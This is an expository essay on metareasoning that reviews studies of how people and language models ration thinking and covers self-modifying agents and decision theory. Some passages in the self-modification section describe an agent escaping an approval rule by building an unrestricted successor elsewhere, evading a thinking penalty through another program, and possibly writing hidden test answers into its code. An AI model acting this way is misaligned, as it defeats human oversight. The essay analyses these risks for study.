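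Even with a fixed fee, it is much easier to show that people adapt to their limits than that they make the best use of them. Almost anyone asked to run a kilometre will jog instead of sprinting, but few will run at their ideal pace. The click experiments similarly support the claim that people adapt their planning to their limits, but not the stronger claim that they plan optimally within them.

### From clicks to thoughts

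In the experiments, an observation stands for a calculation, which reverses Hacking's comparison of calculating to observing. The comparison is imperfect because thinking can't reveal a payoff hidden on a screen, whereas a person planning a holiday already knows much of what she needs and has to work out what follows from it. A click also gives an exact answer that stays in view, while a person planning in her head might misjudge a stop on the route or forget what she had concluded about it.

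Some thoughts also take more effort than others. People recognise faces easily but struggle to multiply two-digit numbers. An experimenter can set the price of a click, but can't use it to work out how much effort a thought takes or how much thinking went into choosing where to click. Someone who puzzles for ten seconds may leave the same record of clicks as someone who clicks at random.

The habit of working forward is some evidence that clicks do resemble ordinary planning. The task didn't reward it, so people probably brought it with them from situations where they can't tell what lies two steps ahead until they have considered the first. But the maps are small, and on Callaway and colleagues' map a participant could uncover everything for 12 points. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* points out that most planning studies with tree-like tasks have used problems simple enough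 to search completely, and that it is still unclear how people handle larger ones.

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* relates how long players take over a move to how much they stand to gain from more thought. The players chose the game and managed their own clocks, so this is better evidence that people ration their thinking outside the laboratory than experiments that charge for each click. It is less useful for finding out how they do it. Researchers can see from the clock that a player spent two minutes on a move, but not which lines she examined. Chess is also far too large for them to calculate exactly what another minute would have been worth to her, so they have to estimate it.

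## How language models divide their thinking between questions

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, and it uses most of its computation on that working. The working is a fuller record of the model's thinking than a chess clock gives of a player's. To produce each token, the model runs its network once on the text so far, then adds the new token to that text. An answer with 4,000 tokens of working therefore takes about 4,000 more runs of the network than an answer with none.

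The steps a language model writes while working on a question are object-level reasoning, and choosing how much to write is a meta-level decision. The best amount varies greatly. A model gains nothing from extra working on 7 × 8 but may need thousands of tokens for a competition problem. If several questions share one token limit, tokens used on one are unavailable to the others.

### Who sets the length

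The simplest arrangement lets the user decide how much computation the model spends on a question. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) mentions reasoning methods that require the user to specify this budget. This adds no computation, but the user has to guess how much work a question needs before the model starts on it. Someone who sends a thousand questions will probably pick one setting for all of them.

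A separate program, called a router, can instead choose for each question. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, built one that decides how many times a model should answer a question before a majority vote settles the result. Ideally, question x gets the number of answers b that maximises

Acc(x, b) − λ × b

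where Acc(x, b) is the chance that the vote is right and λ is a price per answer. Suppose four answers instead of one would raise the chance from 95% to 96% on one question, from 50% to 70% on a second and from 3% to 4% on a third. If λ is 0.03, the three extra answers cost 0.09, so only the second question should get them. With a price, the router can treat each question separately even though they share a budget. If the total comes out too high, the designer raises the price.

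Nobody knows these chances for a new question, so Zhai and colleagues collected 48 answers to each of 200 competition mathematics questions. They worked out the best way to divide answers among the questions, then trained a small program, called a router, to predict it from simple features such as a question's length. When limited to an average of three answers per question, the model DeepSeek-V3 got 57.5% right with the router and 53.4% with the number of answers chosen at random. Their largest reported gain, 12.8%, is less informative because it seems to compare a router that used an average of 2.58 answers per question with a rule that always used two, and a second answer can't outvote the first.

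The model can also make the choice itself. In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict, at every token, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much longer it will run. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.04. An attempt with a 50% chance of success and 10,000 tokens to go is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. One with a 30% chance and 200 tokens to go is worth about 0.29, so a system that can finish only one should finish the second, even though it is less likely to succeed. The predictions come from parts of the network's output that ordinary text doesn't use, so they require no extra runs. This removes most of the overhead that slowed the Othello program MGSS2. Manvi and colleagues report accuracy up to 12% higher than majority voting on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, with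 the same average computation or less.

### One token budget for a whole exam

A model without a router or special training may be able to divide its tokens sensibly between questions if asked to. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this with exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems. Each problem had a stated point value, and the model had one token budget for all of its working. It saw the whole exam at once and could take the problems in any order, skip some or come back to them. Writing out the final answers afterwards didn't count toward the budget.

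Fan and colleagues made 50 exams of each length and gave them to seven models. Five were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They also reordered the same problems and changed how many points each was worth, to tell whether a model was responding to a problem's position, difficulty or value.

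The table shows the rank correlation between the number of tokens spent on a problem and each of these. A value of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. The correlations for position and difficulty each control for the other.

| Tokens compared with | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
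| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models spent fewer tokens on later problems, and this effect was stronger on longer exams. They also mostly worked through the problems in the order they appeared, with a correlation of 0.66 to 0.69 at every exam length. The number of points each problem was worth made almost no difference.

Fan and colleagues think the models use more computation on hard problems only because they keep going once they have started, not because they allocated more in advance. This may be right, but a good allocator would also drop the hardest problems as its budget tightened, which would also weaken the correlation between computation and difficulty. The models' failure to use the points printed beside each problem is harder to justify.

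In 20-problem exams, the five open-weight models did substantial work on 8.1 problems on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on only 4.7. Skipping most of an exam can be sensible if the budget is too small to cover every problem. In a second test, four of the models had to predict what short Python functions would return. A typical question took about 995 tokens when given by itself, so the budget of 3,000 tokens was enough for about three of the 20 questions. When each question is worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, the first three are worth 24 points on average and the three most valuable about 42. The models could have found the most valuable questions by reading the point values, but they followed the order of the page almost exactly (0.99), and their effort was nearly unrelated to the points (0.02).

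For the mathematics problems, Fan and colleagues also estimated which ones gave the most points per token. They had each model attempt every problem separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and counted a problem as worth nothing to a model that failed it. In one set of 10-problem exams, with random points and the easiest problems first, the problems that models chose to work on overlapped 59% with the best-value ones, the same as if they had chosen at random, and 76% with the earliest ones.

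In the same exams, 32% of all tokens went to problems that the model had failed even with the large budget. Often the only way to find out that a problem is too hard for a model is to have the model try it. Each model also had only one attempt with the large budget, so some failures may have been bad luck. A good allocator would therefore still have used some tokens on these problems, though it would presumably have stopped sooner.

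Fan and colleagues compared letting models divide a budget among exam problems with splitting it equally, which requires no metareasoning. This comparison avoids the need to define an ideal allocation. Harder problems earned more points, and in the equal split each problem had a separate prompt and the same share of the budget. With five problems, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves. With ten, they scored 0.4 points lower. With twenty, they scored 5.0 points lower, and all seven models did worse than under the equal split. Poor allocation may not explain the whole difference, because separate prompts also stop the problems from interfering with one another.

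Telling the open-weight models to plan their token use wisely didn't fix this. They spread their tokens more evenly, doing substantial work on 54% of the problems in a 20-problem exam, up from 40%, but didn't direct them to the problems worth the most points. Their effort still mostly followed the order of the problems on the page, with the correlation falling only from 0.64 to 0.60, and it followed the points even less than before (0.08, down from 0.16).

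Working in order lowers scores most when the early problems are both hard and worth little. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower on exams arranged this way than on the same exams with the easy, valuable problems first. The largest open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, tended to work from the back of these exams (a correlation of −0.25) and scored slightly higher on them than with the easy problems first. So not every model works in order, though this one may have chosen the later problems because they were easy rather than because they were valuable.

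The other models may not keep track of how much of their budget they have used. Each model only adds tokens to a text, and that text probably makes the next problem on the page the most likely one to follow. The prompt states the total budget but doesn't show how many tokens remain as the model writes. It also tells the model to "think through each question carefully", which discourages skipping any. Removing that instruction and adding a running count of remaining tokens might improve how the models divide their budget.

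Fan and colleagues may have counted some text toward the wrong problem, because they assigned everything between two problem labels to the first one, including any remarks about other problems. All seven models came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families or combined the two, so the study doesn't show whether the strongest closed models of autumn 2026 divide their tokens any better.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

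Developers can also train a model to stop sooner. De Sabbata and colleagues did this in 2024 by adapting the value of computation that Russell and Wefald used for game programs. If x is a question, y its right answer and z the model's working, they scored the working as

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

The first two terms measure how much the working raised the model's probability of giving the right answer, and the last measures the computation it took. The trainer has the right answer, which a game program lacks, and can use it to measure the gain afterwards. The model doesn't have the answer when someone uses it, so it has to learn from many examples which kinds of question are worth more working.

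De Sabbata and colleagues generated four chains of reasoning for each question, kept those that scored above the average for that question, and retrained the model on them. They set γ, the penalty per token, at 0.1. A chain that is 20 tokens longer than another therefore earns the same score only if it makes the right answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely.

A model with 8 billion parameters then averaged 146 tokens per question and scored 63.5%. A similar method that rewarded only right answers produced an average of 215 tokens and a score of 61.9%. Only the saving in tokens was larger than the margin of error. The trained models also wrote less on questions they could already answer without working, which suggests they had learned to be selective as well as brief. These were short answers by the standards of 2026, when a single problem can take 10,000 tokens.

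Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, had a model choose its length openly. The first word of each response had to be NoThink, Short or Long. During training, a NoThink response had to finish within 1,024 tokens and a Short one within 3,000, or it counted as wrong. A right answer earned a reward that depended on the chosen word and the length of the response:

| Tokens used | NoThink | Short | Long |
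|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | too long | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A correct 256-token NoThink answer earned a reward of 1.25, a correct Long answer earned 1, and a wrong answer earned nothing. A NoThink answer of that length with an 80% chance of being right therefore earned 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 on average, the same as a Long answer that was certain to be right. By setting these rewards, the designers decided in advance how much accuracy the model should give up for brevity.

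In this kind of training, the model tends to settle on a single choice. If one word does slightly better early on, the model uses it more, gets more practice with it and soon stops using the others. Kassenaar and colleagues limited this by forcing the model to try all three words at first, and then by slightly favouring whichever words it was using too little. An earlier attempt with two lengths had failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct answers took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and using more tokens didn't help the model solve the puzzles it got wrong, so it had nothing to learn about when to think longer.

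Competition mathematics problems vary much more in difficulty, and on these the model learned to use all three lengths. It chose NoThink most often for the easiest problems and Long for the hardest, without being told how hard each problem was. The researchers also tested the model, without further training, on school arithmetic and on the harder AIME competition.

| Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
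|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1,930 | 459 |
| Competition mathematics | 79.6% | 78.2% | 4,796 | 2,811 |
| AIME | 24.8% | 24.9% | 12,266 | 10,716 |

The model's choices between Short and Long responses were better than random. The researchers also trained one model that always gave Short responses and another that always gave Long ones. Choosing between those two at random, in proportions that used 2,811 tokens on average, would solve about 75% of the competition problems. The model that made its own choices solved 78.2%.

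Kassenaar and colleagues emphasise that the saving is greatest on easy problems, but the loss of accuracy is also greatest there. On school arithmetic, the model saved about 29,000 tokens for each right answer it lost, compared with about 142,000 on competition mathematics. Someone who needs the arithmetic to be right might prefer the untrained model.

It is also unclear how long the habit would last. The model kept using all three words during the final third of training, but in that period the researchers rewarded all right answers equally, whatever their length, and gradually stopped favouring underused words. They tested only one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

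These methods set the length of one answer at a time, so they don't solve the exam problem, where how much to think about one question depends on the others. Fan and colleagues mention one method that comes closer, ROI-Reasoning, which trains a model to solve or skip each question under one shared limit. The model still has to take the questions in a fixed order.

### When further thinking loses the right answer

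Unlike a game program, which can always ignore the result of examining another position, a language model can't ignore its own working, because everything it writes becomes part of the text that produces the next token. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly counted 220 arrangements after 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 8,000, it rechecked its count, wrongly concluded that it had overcounted and answered 198.

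Zhou and colleagues gave two open-weight models 60 AIME problems with token limits from 500 to 16,000. Whenever a model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. They report that one model's accuracy rose from 37.8% at 2,000 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. That drop of 0.9 percentage points is only about half of one problem in 60, though they take it as evidence that extra thinking had become harmful.

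Their count of lost answers is also unreliable. For each limit, it is supposed to include every right answer that turned wrong between that limit and 16,000 tokens, so it should never grow as the limit rises. Yet it grows from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000. They read 80 of these cases and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected a right answer. This supports the claim that checking can lose right answers, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how many wrong answers checking corrects. The evidence that extra tokens help less and less is stronger than the evidence that they do overall harm.

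### A separate agent to direct the work

One remedy is to store earlier answers and have a separate process decide what to do with them. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which workers solve parts of the problem and a controller decides what they should do next. The controller and workers use the same language model, and all their calls to it count against one budget. As in the mail sorter, metareasoning has to improve the result more than spending the same computation directly on the problem would.

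The controller works in cycles of four stages. First, it updates a short summary of what the workers have established. Second, it lists possible next steps without seeing the remaining budget, so that it doesn't rule out steps that need a lot of computation too early. Third, it weighs these steps against the remaining budget, reasoning in words without calculating a value of computation. Fourth, it writes instructions for the workers and selects which earlier results they will see. For example, if a proof depends on an unchecked step, the controller might have one worker check that step instead of starting a new proof. When the controller stops, it can submit any stored answer, including one from much earlier.

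Dahal and colleagues compared this system with a simpler agent that had the same workers and the same budget, but chose each step in a single call after reading the whole history. They used three models on four tests: olympiad proofs, ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, long chains of reasoning, and rebuilding a program from its documentation and behaviour. The budget was 1,200 calls for each program and 100 for every other problem. Each cell in the table gives the simpler agent's score, followed by the score of the agent with the four-stage controller.

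| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 82.7, 91.3 | 93.3, 94.6 | 78.0, 80.2 |
| Grid puzzles | 77.5, 84.2 | 75.8, 79.2 | 77.5, 80.0 |
| Long reasoning | 53.5, 62.7 | 64.7, 65.1 | 65.3, 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs | 46.9, 48.7 | 63.7, 71.5 | 65.3, 67.2 |

The four-stage controller did better in all twelve comparisons. Some differences are tiny, such as Opus 4.8's gain of 2.5 points on the grid puzzles, or three puzzles out of 120. Twelve results in the same direction would still be unlikely by chance alone, even though they aren't fully independent.

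The two agents had the same call limit but didn't use the same number of calls. When rebuilding programs with GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after about 18% of its allowed calls, or roughly 216. The four-stage system used at least 89% across the three models, so its 7.8-point gain came with about five times as many calls as the simpler agent made. Dahal and colleagues say that their results don't measure efficiency and make no claims about tokens or running time.

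Extra calls alone don't seem to explain the gain. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent doubled its calls from 376 to 768 as its budget grew, but its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3. The four-stage system started lower, scoring 56.6 with 400 calls, and moved ahead only with larger budgets, reaching 67.2 with 1,200. On short jobs the controller uses calls that the workers need, so somebody still has to decide whether a job is long enough to justify a controller. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the design helps, because the summary, the four stages and the access to stored results all changed together.

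Storing earlier answers helps only if the controller can recognise the right one. Dahal and colleagues tested this on the olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof. The controller's verdicts ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 55% for the workers' own confidence, barely better than guessing. With GPT-5.5 on the long reasoning problems, the controller's verdicts were hardly better than the workers'. On the chess problems in that test, the four-stage system did worse than the simpler agent. In a sample of the runs, the researchers found that further checking had sometimes unsettled an answer that was already right.

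## Programs that rewrite their own decision procedures

A language model with tools for editing software can edit the program that runs it. A reader of Pearson's argument about the network card objected that such cases leave no clear line between the meta level and the object level. Deciding whether to change a line of code means predicting what will happen in the world, and an agent can do this with its ordinary reasoning even if the line is part of its own program.

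Designers may want stricter rules for an agent's changes to itself than for its other actions. Suppose an agent needs a person's approval to edit its own code but can write software for its users under its ordinary rules. It could write a new agent without this restriction and start it on another computer. The approval rule would not apply, because the original agent's code would not have changed.

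Pearson replied that the meta level had chosen to put the object-level program in charge. A meta level that predicted well enough would install only programs that follow its decisions, so the objection holds only if the object level predicts better than the meta level. He thought this was probably true of the system he was working on, but not of every system.

His reply works for the copying program, because an overseer can easily see that it will never build anything. The reply is weaker for programs that could build a successor, because an overseer usually hands over decisions that it can't work through itself. Suppose a simple program is worth 10 units and a more capable one is worth 14, but the capable one has a probability q of building a successor that ignores the overseer, which would lose 100. The capable program is then worth 14 − 100q, so the overseer should install it only if q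 is below 0.04. Fifty trial runs without a successor wouldn't establish that, since a program with a q of 0.04 would get through fifty runs without building one about 13% of the time.

The reply also doesn't restore the distinction between the levels. To predict whether a program would build a successor, the overseer has to reason about what that program would do in the world, so the meta level involves the same kind of reasoning even if it may have more authority.

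### The Gödel machine

A designer could instead drop the special rules and use a single utility function to judge ordinary acts, code changes and successors. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that works this way, named after the logician Kurt Gödel.

The machine runs for T time steps. Its initial code contains a problem solver, which deals with the environment and needn't be very good, and a proof searcher. The code also contains axioms, the statements from which proofs begin. These describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, how the environment may respond, what counts as a reward or a cost, and the initial code itself. Utility at time t is the expected total of all rewards from then on:

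u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs short programs that build proofs. They can add only axioms and statements that follow from earlier ones, so they can't produce an invalid proof.
2. These programs can also write a candidate rewrite, which may replace nearly all of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.
3. The searcher checks whether the latest statement it has proved is a target theorem, which has the form u(switch at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁).
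4. If there is still enough time before t₁, the machine waits until then and hands control to the rewrite.

The right-hand side of the theorem accounts for the time spent searching. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps running its present code, which goes on searching, so the utility of not switching includes whatever the searcher would find later and the time it would take to find it.

Suppose 1,000 seconds remain and the present code earns 1 unit a second. The searcher has found a rewrite that would earn 1.5 units a second but would end the search. With another 200 seconds, the search would find a rewrite that earns 1.6. Switching now is worth 1,500 units, while waiting is worth 200 + 800 × 1.6 = 1,480, so the machine should switch. With 2,000 seconds left, switching is worth 3,000 and waiting is worth 3,080, so it should wait. In either case, a rewrite that earned 1.5 and kept the searcher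 running at the same speed would be better than both options.

This comparison counts all later computations, whereas MGSS* assumes a single step. It also counts each rewrite's effect on later ones, which is why Schmidhuber says it collapses all meta levels into one. The machine therefore needs no further level to check its changes, though a designer still has to supply the axioms and the first searcher.

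The machine can change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is good according to the present one. It wouldn't adopt a function that promised enormous rewards for nothing, because the present function assigns no value to those rewards. It would apply the same test to a successor on another computer.

### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, assuming its axioms are consistent. By "globally optimal" he means that running the rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. He argues that waiting includes every alternative the searcher might find later, so a proof that running the rewrite is better than waiting already accounts for all of them.

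The theorem establishes only that the machine is right to stop searching when it does. A much better program may exist, but if finding it would take too long, the machine should keep what it has. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful.

It guarantees even less about speed. Schmidhuber's example of a proof searcher gives each proof-building program a share of the time equal to its probability, which is K⁻ⁿ for a program of n instructions, each chosen from K possible ones. He proves that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the right program would need by itself. But the constant depends on the inverse of that program's probability, which is 64^20, or about 10^36, for a program of 20 instructions chosen from 64. Even if the program needed only one step, Pearson's processor would take about 140 quadrillion years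 to carry out that many instructions.

Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up its own searcher. It needn't calculate exact utilities to do this, since it might easily prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to make the change. But the original searcher has to find that proof first. He ends by asking which useful theorems a designer should supply as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

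The machine also ignores any improvement it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and many other statements have proofs too long to find. Schmidhuber says this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong for programming, where people constantly test changes they can't prove useful.

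### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it. The agent can run commands, and it can view or overwrite whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
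2. A separate language model reads a record of the parent failing at a task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

In step 3, the parent receives the improvement as a description of a software problem, much like the ones in its tests. The commenter's point holds here in practice because, for this agent, changing its own code is an ordinary coding task.

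The rule in step 1 gives each agent a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This turned out to be useful. The ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

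After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are low by present standards. They also tested versions with parts of the system removed:

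| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points even without self-modification, when the original agent made every change. Self-modification added another 11 points, so most of the gain came from repeatedly changing and testing agents. The table also shows 38% on Polyglot, but that is the score on 50 tasks, and the score on the full benchmark was 30.7%. The system had picked its best agent partly by its scores on those 50 tasks, which favours agents that were lucky on them.

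Some of the improvements carried over to other settings. The best agent from SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. With the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the best Polyglot agent two other models, it scored only about one point higher than the original agent.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the versions without self-modification or without an archive. Testing was probably the largest expense, at roughly $14,000, because testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 and about half of the 80 new agents could edit code well enough to be tested beyond the first ten tasks. The system has no step that compares this cost with the expected improvement, whereas a Gödel machine would include it in the target theorem. The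 researchers decided when to stop by setting the number of rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also kept agents from changing the language model, the tests, the rules of the archive or the way the system picks parents. The model that proposed improvements was given the hidden tests for the task the agent had failed, so an agent could in principle have written the answers into its code. The researchers inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

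### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system relies on the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. This is plausible for coding agents, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would probably be no better at editing its own code. A designer could add a separate program to improve the improver, but that program would be fixed, and the regress of deciding how to decide would start again.

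In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the part that does the task and the part that makes changes into one program that can edit both. The system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on the Polyglot coding benchmark, though it wasn't tailored to coding, and it also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It added a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance to its own code. The part that makes changes was still useful when the researchers moved it to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics. The program is also told how many rounds remain, so it can plan around that limit. But in the main experiments, the language model, the tests and the method for choosing which earlier versions to modify remained fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown that improvement speeds up over time.

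Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges a possible parent by how well its descendants do. By this measure, an agent that solves 40% of its tasks may be a better parent than one that solves 45%, if the first agent's descendants solve 50% and the second's solve 30%. It is closer to the target theorem, which also accounts for what a rewrite makes possible later. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has already tested.

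Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, instead gave the agents better evidence about what to change. An agent sees two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt and another agent's at the same task. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on ten features of its code, and any one of them might be faulty. If the same fault makes it fail a second task, and only two of the ten features affect both tasks, the agent needs to consider only those two. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the code around the model. That gain doesn't measure how much better the system is than the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it started with a much stronger model.

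### Code as an option and time as an outcome

Describing a program that rewrites its own decision procedure mixes the agent level with the code level in three ways. The program can have the option of changing its own code, its running time is part of the outcome, and other agents may respond to its code.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the contrasting example of Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller, so we can list his options without describing how his brain works. But one option for an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was to replace its whole-file editor with one that changes single pieces of text. To predict the result, we have to describe the code and the language model that will use it. The choice of network software was similar, except that the overseer didn't replace itself.

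An agent's running time matters because computing delays action. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that realises at 8 p.m. that its fridge is empty, when the shops close at 8:30. It should set off at once and plan the details of the route later, because if it worked out the perfect route first, it would arrive after closing time.

A designer can also deliberately penalize computation in the utility function. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes a machine that sells tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1, where the player may cash in only her best one. If her best ticket so far is x, another will improve it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. If each ticket costs c, she should stop once x is above 1 − √(2c), which is 0.8 when c is 0.02 and 0.6 when c is 0.08. If we treat tickets as plans, an agent that loses utility by thinking should take the first plan that is good enough. The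 designer hopes this will make the agent less likely to find an extreme plan that the designer would have hated.

The agent could avoid the penalty for thinking by having another program think for it, just as it could get around a ban on self-modification by building a successor. The post acknowledges this and suggests that an agent which settles for a good enough plan may never look for the loophole. But if the agent has a 1% chance of finding the loophole at each step, it has a 63% chance of finding it within 100 steps, and after that the penalty no longer limits its search.

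### An agent that can simulate its predictor

The third kind of mixing arises when others can read the agent's code. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave the visible $1,000 behind. In one version, the predictor can read the agent's program, but the agent has much more computing power and can simulate her.

The agent simulates the predictor and learns her prediction. Whatever it is, taking both boxes earns the agent $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but she can prove that a program of this kind always takes both boxes. She therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that always took just the closed box would get $1 million.

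Computation can therefore lower an agent's payoff here even if it uses no resources. The agent could ignore the result of its simulation, as a board-game program can, but it gets the million only if the predictor can tell beforehand that it will do so.

Updateless decision theory takes far too much computation to deal with this in practice. Under the theory, an agent chooses the best plan for responding to anything it might learn, judging the plan as if it hadn't learned any of it yet, and then follows the plan. An agent that will make 20 yes-or-no observations and then choose between two acts has 2^(2^20) plans to consider, a number with about 316,000 digits.

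In the discussion thread *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?*, someone asks how such an agent should decide how long to think before it acts. One reply suggests choosing a policy early and thinking longer afterwards. After a little thought, the agent could adopt the policy "if I prove that the predictor expects me to take both boxes, I will take only one." This would make such a prediction false, so the predictor is less likely to make it. An agent that proves what the predictor expects before adopting a policy can only treat the prediction as a fact.

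The same approach may help in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The first player adopts the policy of predicting the second player's move and copying it. If the second player knows this, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she should cooperate. The first player has to think long enough to find this policy, but he must adopt it before he works out her move.

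The reply describes the Newcomb policy as speculation, and its author hadn't written a program to implement it. Nobody in the thread has a rule for how early to choose the plan. The policy also depends on whether the predictor can verify it. Suppose she verifies it with probability v and otherwise expects the agent to take both boxes. Taking only the closed box is then worth v × $1 million, which is more than a certain $1,000 if v is above 0.001.

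Whether a predictor can verify an agent's choice depends on how the agent's program is written. One program might take the closed box immediately, while another takes it after a long calculation that never changes the outcome. Both make the same choice, but a predictor with little computing power may be able to check only the shorter program. The agent's payoff can therefore depend on its program as well as on which box it takes.

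### Confusion or change of description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several stances for predicting what a system will do. We take the intentional stance when we ask what a rational agent with the system's beliefs and aims would do, and the design stance when we ask what the system's parts are built to do. These stances roughly match agent-level and code-level descriptions, and only the design stance lets us predict that the exhaustive chess program will lose on time.

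One view is that discussions of predictors confuse which program a designer should build to earn the most with what an agent should do once it faces the boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the program that earns the most leaves the $1,000 behind, but under causal decision theory an agent already facing the boxes should take both. Knowing which program to build doesn't automatically settle what the agent should do.

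Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure appears, including in a predictor's calculation. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that the theory is "not playing the same game" as causal and evidential decision theory, and proposes calling it commitment theory instead. The post gives the example of a predictor who threatens to release an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. If you can commit to refusing, and she can foresee this, she gains nothing by threatening you. But once she has made the threat, it may be better to pay. Whether to commit and whether to pay are different choices made at different times, so a theory that is right about the first could still be wrong about the second.

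The opposing view is that an agent can legitimately describe itself both as a decision-maker and as a program. Dennett thought we should use whichever stance predicts best for the effort involved, and a program that can read its own code may predict itself better from the design stance. The Gödel machine combines the two descriptions. Its target theorem compares two expected utilities, and facts about its code are among the facts about the world used to prove it. If a predictor also reads the code, an agent that ignored this would overlook the predictor's ability to anticipate its choices.

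Defenders of functional decision theory can add that, at the code level, the agent's act is as settled as its policy. A deterministic program will take whichever boxes its code implies. If we can still say it chooses an act, it seems arbitrary to deny that it chooses a policy.

This is a good reply to the charge that the mixing makes no sense, but it doesn't show that the agent should leave the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theorists can accept both descriptions and still say that only the effects of the act count. The change of description seems legitimate when we can say who is choosing, when, and between what. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent stays in the archive unchanged, a separate model proposes what to change, and a fixed script selects which agents make changes, so saying that the machine improves itself misdescribes who is choosing.

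Someone who writes the agent's program before the predictor reads it can avoid the dispute about Newcomb's problem. Her choice of program causes the prediction, so the same program is best under both causal and evidential decision theory. She should write one that takes only the closed box and is short enough for the predictor to check.
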